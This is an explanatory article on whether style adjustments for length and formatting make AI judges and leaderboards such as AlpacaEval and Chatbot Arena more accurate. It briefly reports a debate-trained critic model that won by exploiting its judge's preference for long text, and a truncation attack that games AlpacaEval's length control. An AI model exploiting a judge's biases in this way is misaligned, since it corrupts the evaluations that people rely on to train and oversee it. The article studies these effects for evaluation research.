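# Testing whether style adjustments make judges of arguments more accurate

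## What a style adjustment does and how it can be tested

A style adjustment is a procedure for removing the influence of presentation from decisions about which of two answers or arguments is better. People who compare answers often favour the longer, more heavily formatted or more confident one, and so do many of the AI models that now replace them as judges. AI developers use these comparisons to rank and train their models, so the preference can affect both the rankings and the trained models. Several adjustments exist and change the outcomes of comparisons, but showing that they make those outcomes correct more often requires separate evidence.

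The question matters for AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems on problems that their supervisors cannot easily solve alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game. Two models each state an answer to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Debate helps only if the judge's decisions depend on which answer is true rather than on how it is presented. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and his colleagues said that only experiments could show where this holds. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, pointed out that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

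Results so far are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised the share of correct decisions among human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, just short of statistical significance. Presentation can decide a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play two roles before a weaker AI judge, one solving mathematics problems and the other criticising the solutions. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long text.

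In an invented example, two models debate whether Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to circle the Sun. It does. This known correct answer is the *ground-truth label*, and it does not depend on any judge. One model argues: "Yes. Venus turns once in about 243 Earth days and circles the Sun in about 225." The other argues: "No. It is well established that planets rotate much faster than they orbit. Earth turns once a day and needs a year to circle the Sun, and Mars and Jupiter follow the same pattern. Venus, a rocky planet about as big as Earth, clearly does too."

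The *judge* is the person or AI model that chooses between the two arguments, and the *verdict* is its choice for this pair. The *margin* is how strongly the judge favours one side, measured as a difference between two scores or as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks that side). The sign of the margin gives the verdict. A *style feature* is a measurable property of presentation, such as length (46 words in the second argument and 16 in the first) or the use of the phrases "well established" and "clearly". *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts, over many pairs, that pick the side with the correct answer.

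### Subtracting the style term

The basic adjustment treats the margin as a sum:

margin = content + c × (style difference)

Content is how the judge would compare the two arguments if their style were equal. The style difference is easy to measure, for example by counting words. The coefficient c is how much one unit of style difference adds to the margin. An analyst estimates c from many verdicts, usually with a logistic regression (a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome), and then subtracts the style term from each margin.

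Suppose the judge's margin for the short argument about Venus is −0.40 in log-odds, which corresponds to a 40% chance of picking it. The verdict then goes to the long argument, which is wrong. The short argument is 30 words shorter, so the style difference is −3 in units of ten words. If c, estimated from earlier verdicts, is 0.25, the style term is 0.25 × (−3) = −0.75, and the adjusted margin is −0.40 − (−0.75) = +0.35. This raises the chance of picking the short argument to 59%, so the verdict now goes to the short argument.

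Everything here depends on c, and c is hard to pin down. A margin of −0.40 fits a judge with c = 0.25 who found the short argument better on content. It fits equally well a judge with c = 0 who ignored length and found the pattern among the planets convincing. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that further comparisons cannot separate the two when every answer has its own unknown quality and one fixed style. Write θ for an answer's quality and x for its style. Add δx to every θ, for any number δ, and lower c by δ. For any two answers a and b,

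(θₐ + δxₐ) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(xₐ − x_b) = θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b)

so the probability of every possible verdict stays the same. They confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts by AI judges comparing answers to factual questions, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c at all. In the model they studied, an assumption picks the value: that quality and style are uncorrelated. The calculation then counts as bias whatever part of the judge's preference happens to go along with length.

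Analysts who rank AI models can partly avoid this problem, because each model writes many answers of different lengths and they can estimate c from that variation. But an answer that is long by its own model's standards may also be a better answer. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang gave this example in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* and conceded that their observational analysis does not account for it.

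### Single verdicts and rankings

The Venus calculation changes a verdict, whereas the best-known adjustments change only a ranking of AI models, which condenses thousands of verdicts into one score per model. Many rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that turns pairwise wins and losses into a strength score for each competitor. Li and colleagues adjust for style by adding style differences to the regression behind Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a regression with a length term, which the analyst sets to zero before computing how often a model wins.

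Suppose a model beats a reference model in 60 of 100 comparisons, and the fitted regression predicts that it would win 48 if the answers were equal in length. Its length-controlled win rate is 48%, and it may drop several places in the ranking. The judge's 60 verdicts in its favour don't change, and if the judge picked the worse answer in 20 of the 100 comparisons, those 20 mistakes remain. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, makes this point about AlpacaEval, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) likewise describes the length control in another benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2, as recombining the same judgments without rerunning the judge. Such an adjustment cannot change the share of verdicts that are correct. Only the ranking can become more accurate, and checking whether it has requires a separate measure of how good the models are.

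Adjusting for style can change rankings substantially. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from a French government-backed arena and adjusted for formatting, length and linguistic features such as vocabulary variety. Of 116 models, 36 moved by ten ranks or more, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places. However, comparisons with external benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted rankings measured capability better, and the researchers recommended publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side.

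A style adjustment can also change which of two models ranks higher. In Ayyagari's data, three AI judges all placed Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Qwen's answers averaged 2,577 characters and Claude's 1,471. When Ayyagari controlled for length, the order depended on the judge and on the choice between two reasonable adjustments. The verdicts alone are not enough to determine which order is right.

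### Length as evidence and length as filler

A changed ranking or a weaker correlation between verdicts and length does not show that a style adjustment made the judge more accurate. Replacing every verdict with a coin toss would change the ranking and remove the correlation with length, but accuracy would be 50%. An adjustment that deletes useful information can have the same effects to a lesser degree.

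Whether the information is useful depends on why the longer argument is longer. In the Venus debate, the wrong side had no measurement to offer and filled the space with other planets and confident phrases. This padding made its argument longer, and the length affected the judge's margin; whether the side was right had no bearing on this. In a debate about whether 997 is prime, the side that correctly says it is needs 30 extra words because it lists the remainder of 997 on division by each of the eleven primes up to 31. The other side just asserts that 7 divides it. Here the correct side has more evidence available, which both lengthens its argument and persuades the judge, so the same c = 0.25 has the opposite effect from the one it has in the Venus debate.

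| Debate | What the extra words contain | Margin for the correct side | Style term | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | Filler | −0.40 (verdict wrong) | −0.75 | +0.35 (verdict right) |
| 997 | Evidence | +0.40 (verdict right) | +0.75 | −0.35 (verdict wrong) |

The judge sided with the longer argument in both debates before the adjustment and with the shorter one in both afterwards. Accuracy stayed at one in two. The 997 debate is a case of *over-correction*, in which the adjustment removes so much of style's influence that it also removes useful information or makes the judge favour the plainer side.

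Both patterns occur in real data, though the clearest examples come from judges of answers, not debates. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six AI judges mark answers to open-ended exam questions against official marking schemes. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a typical rank correlation between +0.60 and +0.74. Lin concluded that the judges were rewarding coverage rather than length, because one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's and earned practically the same average mark (0.875 of the maximum against 0.868). In Lin's explanation, an answer that met more of the marking criteria was both longer and better.

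*JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case. It had people compare outputs that were generated at different levels of quality, and the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of pairs. The human judges picked the better one 66.9% of the time, so they would have been far more accurate if they had always chosen the longer output. Adjusting verdicts for length is unlikely to help on such material.

Xu and colleagues found that style corrections made AI judges more accurate in some tests and less accurate in others. LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs with human labels, and parts of it contain worse answers that are superficially attractive. On one of those parts, a correction for length and format, fitted using the labels, raised a judge's agreement with them from 58% to 86%. Longer summaries tended to be better in SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. After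 a length correction fitted without labels, the judge identified only 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. In the study's simulations, the benefit of correction shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and length grew, and eventually became a loss.

A full debate is likely to contain both explanation and padding. Kenton and colleagues used limits of up to 150 words per critique to stop their critic from exploiting the judge, but they also consider the limits a drawback, because a critic with so little room cannot always explain a subtle error well enough for the judge to follow. A word limit restricts the arguments before the judge reads them, and a style adjustment changes the margin afterwards, but neither distinguishes explanation from padding.

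### Two tests

One way to test an adjustment is to score verdicts against ground-truth labels. The judge decides a set of pairs for which the correct side is known, then the analyst applies the adjustment and compares accuracy before and after. Only verdicts that flip affect the change in accuracy. If an adjustment flips 60 of 1,000 verdicts, 35 from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by only one percentage point. This test measures what users of a judge care about most, which is whether the adjustment makes it right more often on material of this kind.

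Labels for debates are easiest to get where a computer can check the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems with test cases and abstract grid puzzles with a single correct solution. They scored whether an AI judge accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and found that adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. They were testing debate and made no style adjustment, but the same labels could be used to test one. A style adjustment to a ranking of models can be tested by comparing the ranking with separate evidence about the models, such as their accuracy on benchmarks with known answers.

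The other test is a *controlled perturbation*. A researcher changes the style of an argument, tries to keep its content the same, and observes whether the margin moves. This tests whether the judge responds to style itself and whether the adjustment removes that response. It does not measure accuracy, because a judge that chose at random would also be unaffected by style. Human judges do respond to style. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), evaluators rated reviews of scientific papers, and the experimenters had lengthened some of the reviews without adding anything of value. The lengthened reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73.

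Researchers can test the effect of length by both lengthening and shortening answers. The dataset in *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes examples of each. A judge who simply likes length should prefer the expanded version to the original and the original to the shortened one. A judge who attends to quality should also prefer the original to the shortened version, but should not prefer the expanded version to the original.

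Perturbation can also be used to estimate the coefficient c, which ordinary comparisons cannot reveal. When the judge compares the short Venus argument with a copy padded with 30 extra words, the content is the same on both sides and cancels out. If the margin for the short version is −0.75, averaged over both orders of presentation, then c is 0.25 per ten words. This estimate requires no assumption about how quality and length are related. Xu and colleagues showed that c can be estimated from the verdicts alone by pairing a terse and a wordy version of each answer in this way. They also found that raw word count can be the wrong feature to adjust for. GPT-4o-mini always preferred an elaborated answer to a terse one with equal content, but it marked down answers with obvious filler.

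A few trusted labels can also help determine whether to apply an adjustment at all. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that applies the correction only if it agrees with those labels at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With ten or more labelled comparisons, the rule never applied the correction where length was a sign of quality, in 6,000 trials at each number of labels. But even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the sets where length was a distraction. The correction's effect also varied among the fifteen AI judges tested. For five cheaper models, correcting for wordiness raised the share of best answers recovered by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference to most of the strongest models, which already ranked the answers perfectly, and it lowered the share from 93% to 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly favoured shorter answers.

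## Length control in AlpacaEval, checked against human rankings

AlpacaEval ranks AI models by having an AI judge compare their answers with those of a fixed reference model. Its tasks are open-ended and have no ground-truth labels, so the judge's accuracy can't be measured directly. Yann Dubois, Balázs Galambosi, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto therefore needed other evidence that the length adjustment they added in 2024 improved the ranking. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, they compared the new ranking with one built from human votes, measured how much scores changed when models were asked for shorter or longer answers, and tried to cheat the adjustment. Two leaderboards built on human votes, Chatbot Arena and the French compar:IA, later adapted the regression used for the adjustment. All of this evidence comes from judges comparing answers, not from debates.

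### From the raw win rate to the length-controlled one

The tested model and a reference model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. The benchmark did not originally control for length, because people had shown similar biases on the same data. But once it became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

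The adjustment estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the reference model's. It begins with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

Here m is the tested model, b is the reference model and x is the instruction. The logistic function converts log-odds into a probability. The *model term*, θₘ − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the reference. In the *length term*, Δ is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φₘ is the weight given to length. The *instruction term* accounts for some tasks being harder than others for the reference model. In it, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ values determine how much that difficulty matters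 for each model. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the reference gets a value of 0.76, two standard deviations give 0.96, and three give 0.995. Using tanh therefore assumes that each additional standard deviation of length matters much less than the one before.

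The second step sets the length term to zero and averages over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

Suppose that for one instruction the model term is −0.5, the instruction term is +0.1, φₘ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The model, instruction and length terms add up to +0.36, so the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

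The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores exactly 50% against itself, and if model A scores 60% against model B, then B scores 40% against A. Dubois and colleagues point out that most other corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lack these properties.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty of the instructions once, from all models together, and then fits the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the others' scores. Each model has its own length coefficient, which depends on whether that model did better on the instructions where its answer was long relative to the reference. Removing the effect of length can therefore also remove credit for real quality that goes with a model's longer answers.

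The adjustment changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the reference model's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the reference model's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The biggest losses in rank were among open models trained on human preferences, which fits the hypothesis that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

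### Agreement with human votes

The first check compares AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Visitors to the Arena can choose one of two anonymous models, call a tie, or vote that "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that they learn the models' names only after voting. At the time of the AlpacaEval study, the Arena had not yet introduced its own style adjustment.

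For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.94 with raw win rates and 0.98 with length-controlled ones. If there are no ties, this means a model's positions in the two rankings typically differed by about 3.8 places (root-mean-square) with raw win rates and 2.2 with length control. The improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, calculated by recomputing the correlations on many random resamples of the data. This is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence that length control improved agreement is suggestive.

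Even if the improvement were certain, it would show only that the adjusted benchmark predicts human preferences better. Dubois and colleagues called the Arena a "silver standard" because internet voters may go by surface features and overlook qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. If voters themselves reward length, the benchmark that best matches their ranking would have the same length bias as they do, rather than none. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is therefore good evidence that the raw benchmark's scores depended on length in a way that the human ranking did not. It cannot show whether the remaining influence of length, in the AI judge or in the voters, is justified.

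### Asking for shorter and longer answers

For the second check, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with their standard prompt, with a request to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible. They argued that a good benchmark should not depend much on such instructions. The table gives the win rates for the concise and detailed prompts in per cent, and the gap between them in percentage points.

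| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Raw: gap | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the reference) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 |
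| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 percentage points across the three prompts, and its length-controlled win rate varied by fewer than 10. The researchers measured sensitivity as the standard deviation across the prompts relative to the size of the score, and it fell from about 25% to 10%. The improvement varied by model. Mixtral's scores became almost constant, but the gap between GPT-4's concise and detailed answers narrowed only from 13.8 points to 12.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap grew slightly in points but shrank relative to its score, and Alpaca 7B's did not shrink by either measure.

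The remaining gaps may not be errors. A model told to be brief leaves things out, and one told to be detailed adds examples, qualifications and further steps. If the longer answer is more useful, a benchmark that gives both the same score has over-corrected. Because the prompts change content and length together, the check can show that the adjustment makes scores less sensitive to the easy trick of asking for more detail, but not how sensitive they should be.

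In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) estimated how much information an answer contained by its conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Requests for detail raised this measure, requests for brevity lowered it, and GPT-4's win rates moved in the same direction. They also tested answers that were longer but no more informative. A GPT-4 answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the original, and answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did much worse than the originals. On this evidence, the AI judge was mostly rewarding the additional information that usually comes with length. But conditional entropy is only a rough measure of useful information, since a surprising falsehood also scores highly.

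Hu and his colleagues proposed controlling length before the judge reads the answers. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, keeps reference answers of several lengths and compares each tested answer with one of similar length. This requires new verdicts from the judge, whereas the regression is applied to existing ones. The researchers used AdapAlpaca to study direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training raised win rates on both versions of the benchmark, but by less when the lengths matched, so part of the apparent gain on the original came from longer answers.

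### Gaming the adjustment with truncated answers

The third check was whether the adjustment can be exploited. Suppose a developer keeps the few answers that are clearly better than the reference and about as long, and cuts the rest to a few characters. The model wins when its answer has normal length and loses when its answer is very short. A simple regression attributes the losses to length by giving the length term a large coefficient. When the second step sets the length difference to zero, the regression predicts that the model would have won many of the comparisons it lost, although the truncated answers were worthless.

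Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers. The altered set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which simple length control raised to 25.9%. They then added *regularization*, a penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This reduced the win rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models that were not cheating.

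The attack did not help GPT-4, whose versions near the top of the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates of 30% or more with their ordinary answers. But it shows that the adjustment can offset losses that a model deserved. Even with regularization, the adjusted score was more than three times the raw score. A model could benefit in the same way without any attempt to game the benchmark if its answers were short because it had failed to complete the task.

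The researchers ran the same checks on two simpler corrections. A *length-balanced* win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer was longer than the reference and its win rate on those where it was shorter. A *length-normalized* win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from truncation (percentage points) |
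|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The regression did best on the first two checks, and normalization was harder to game. The largest improvement in correlation had a p-value of 0.07, so the correlations alone are a weak reason to prefer one correction to another. The truncation test distinguishes the corrections much better, and it needs no human votes because everyone can agree that a worthless answer should lose. The researchers tested their method on only one benchmark, with fairly simple English instructions and a single prompt for the judge.

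### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The reference ranking soon received an adjustment of its own. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post in which Li and colleagues introduced style control for Chatbot Arena, began with a puzzle: GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high in the Arena and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low, compared with people's experience of using them. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the Arena, added four style features to its Bradley-Terry regression: the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression becomes

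P(A wins) = logistic[ β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ]

where β is a model's strength and each z is a difference in one style feature. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum and then normalizes the result. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens the ratio is about 0.02, and for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The leaderboard then ranks models by β. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one uses the same style coefficients for every model.

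Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28 for each unit of the normalized difference in length. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers also contain more lists and the coefficient then included part of the effect of length. The choice of features also affected the ranks, as a selection from the August 2024 leaderboard shows (models can share a rank).

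| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On a subset of hard prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th. People expected changes in this direction, but matching expectations doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Because its analysis was observational, LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials of the effects of length and formatting.

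In April 2025 the Arena, by then called LMArena, extended the method to tone. It counted emojis and had an AI model classify each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these features in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to mock them. When users ask for a harsh tone, a regression that treats tone as mere style removes some of the credit for following instructions. Arena again described the analysis as observational.

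Style control is now routine. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as an extension of the site's Bradley-Terry ranking, and compar:IA turns it on by default. When Zilinskas and colleagues recorded compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. They called the result plausible to anyone who already expected GPT-5.3 to lead, but did not count it as independent validation.

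The coefficients do not carry over automatically from one setting to another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its leaderboard of search-based answers, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two other biases it had found in votes collected during ongoing conversations. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage.

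Zilinskas and his colleagues also repeated AlpacaEval's first check on compar:IA's ranking, using Arena's as the reference. For 49 models on both sites, the correlation between the raw rankings was 0.792. Controlling compar:IA's ranking for formatting raised it to 0.800, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding length and linguistic features lowered it to 0.710, a statistically significant drop. Against Arena's style-controlled ranking, the corresponding correlations were 0.768, 0.808 and 0.735. Removing more of the influence of style made the two sites' rankings less similar, but the comparison doesn't show whether compar:IA's ranking became worse or only less like another set of human preferences.

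### How presentation moves human votes

A preference for longer answers can be a real preference about content. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated them. Length had the most weight in the ratings of any feature examined, although the survey had never mentioned it. In their comments, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A single length coefficient for all voters averages over these differences and subtracts the same amount whether a voter wanted a thorough explanation or was simply impressed by length.

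*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and that models winning more comparisons tended to score lower on the safety-critical criteria. A medical benchmark that agreed closely with these preferences would be a poor measure of safety.

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, runs another leaderboard based on human votes. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time, and these controls together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Voters preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggested that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but said an unmeasured difference between the answers might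 explain the pattern.

Later evidence favours the second explanation. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied delays on compar:IA that were caused by congestion at model providers and so were unrelated to the answers' content. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers gained no detectable advantage, and the estimates ruled out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for a doubling of the wait. The two sites differ in their users and models, so this does not refute Scale AI's finding. But a coefficient estimated from ordinary votes can easily include the effects of other differences between slow and fast models.

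Chen and her colleagues also analysed a randomized comparison that compar:IA had created unintentionally. To save money, the site began storing answers to repeated prompts in March 2026. When a model had already answered a prompt, the site randomly showed the visitor either a stored answer from that model or a new one, which appeared as the model wrote it. Stored answers typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, and new ones took 4.3 seconds. Among 1,005 votes that picked a winner, showing a stored answer instead of a new one reduced the model's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points.

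The researchers then compared votes on 265 texts that had been shown both gradually and all at once. The same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. This comparison was not itself randomized, but differences in wording cannot explain the gap. Voters still cited substance to justify their choices. They were 23 points less likely to call the same text complete when it appeared at once, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

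The experiment randomized the delivery of answers, not their length or formatting, so it does not supply the coefficients that LMSYS wanted to measure. It does show how much presentation can change human votes when the content stays the same. Style control based on a regression on length, headers, bold text and lists would leave this whole effect in the ranking, because the two presentations of the same text do not differ in any of those features.

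Arena now also uses these votes to build automated judges. According to its *Product Changelog*, it has offered rankings by reward models built on millions of its users' preferences since July 2026. Such a model can learn the voters' taste for length and formatting along with their judgments of quality, and a high correlation with the human ranking would not show which it had learned.

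## Style control in model rankings, checked against benchmark accuracy

The evidence on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena compares adjusted rankings with human preferences, which may themselves reward style. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) instead compares rankings with models' accuracy on benchmark questions. AI judges compared the models' answers, and Remeli and Hardt ranked the models from the verdicts with and without a style adjustment. The unadjusted rankings were already close to the accuracy rankings on most benchmarks, and adjusting for style improved them only a little. The judges compared answers rather than debates, and the study tested the accuracy of the rankings rather than of individual verdicts.

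### Judging without the answer key

The five benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (difficult questions from many academic fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Some of these are normally multiple-choice, but a single letter has no style for a judge to react to, so Remeli and Hardt removed the options and had models write out their answers. They left out questions that need the options, such as picking the odd one out.

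The judge saw two models' answers to the same question, without the correct answer, and chose the one it considered more likely to be correct. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Remeli and Hardt collected about 5,000 to 115,000 verdicts per benchmark and calculated Bradley-Terry scores from them. They then refitted the regression with the four style features that Li and colleagues had introduced in Chatbot Arena. Another version corrected for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own family.

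The reference ranking ordered the same models by accuracy, counting only the questions a model attempted on SimpleQA. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the accuracy figures came from the original format with options, so the change of format, rather than the judge, may explain some of the disagreement between the two rankings.

### How many pairs of models were out of order

Remeli and Hardt compared rankings using *Kendall's distance*, the share of model pairs that are in opposite orders in two rankings. Suppose the order of four models is P, Q, R, S by accuracy and Q, R, P, S by the judge's verdicts. Of the six possible pairs, P and Q are in opposite orders, as are P and R, so the distance is 2/6, or 33%. The distance is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed rankings, and 50% on average for a random order.

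Kendall's τ, a correlation, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, here 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. It contains the same information as the distance, which equals (1 − τ)/2. Neither measure distinguishes one large error from several small ones. The order Q, P, S, R also has a distance of 33%, although every model is only one place from its correct position.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-20b without any style correction.

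| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairs of models | Pairs out of order | Kendall's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 66 | 4 | 6.0% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 351 | 26 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 78 | 6 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 45 | 4 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 55 | 11 | 20% |

SimpleQA was the hardest test for the judge, which could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. By comparing answers, it still put four-fifths of the model pairs in the right order. When it marked each answer right or wrong separately, it put 38% of the pairs in the wrong order. But OpenAI's o3, which answered 59% of the questions correctly, ranked the models more accurately when it marked answers separately.

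The models varied widely in ability, which makes agreement easier. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on AI judges in information retrieval, warns that a large and diverse set of systems can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart. Remeli and Hardt had also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. To check the effect, they restored these models for GSM8K, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41. Kendall's τ fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, so about 9% of the pairs were out of order instead of 7.4%.

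### A modest gain from style correction

Correcting for style somewhat improved the agreement between model rankings and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and the improvements were similarly small for the other judges. Most of the benchmarks left little room for improvement. On MMLU-Pro, even a perfect correction could have fixed the order of only four pairs of models. SimpleQA left more room, but much of the error there may have come from the judge not knowing the answers, which a style correction can't fix.

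The judge may also have had only a weak preference for style. Remeli and Hardt asked it which answer was correct, whereas Arena voters choose the answer they prefer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, and found correlations of about 0.01 or less between the difference in length and the verdict. One of these judges was gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of Remeli and Hardt's main judge. If their main judge also barely responded to length, correcting for length would have had little effect.

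Still, Remeli and Hardt had reason to expect a larger effect. In about 58% of their comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. The judge could not choose between these *pairs of equal correctness* on correctness, so it had to rely on something else, such as presentation. If presentation were unrelated to accuracy, these verdicts would only have added noise to the ranking.

When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only pairs of equally correct answers, τ was still 0.68, down from 0.80, so about 16% of model pairs were out of order instead of 10%. The more accurate model therefore tended to win even when its answer was no more correct than the other model's. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer were more informative on some benchmarks, and using only those pairs reduced the distance from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

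### Repeated text after the final answer

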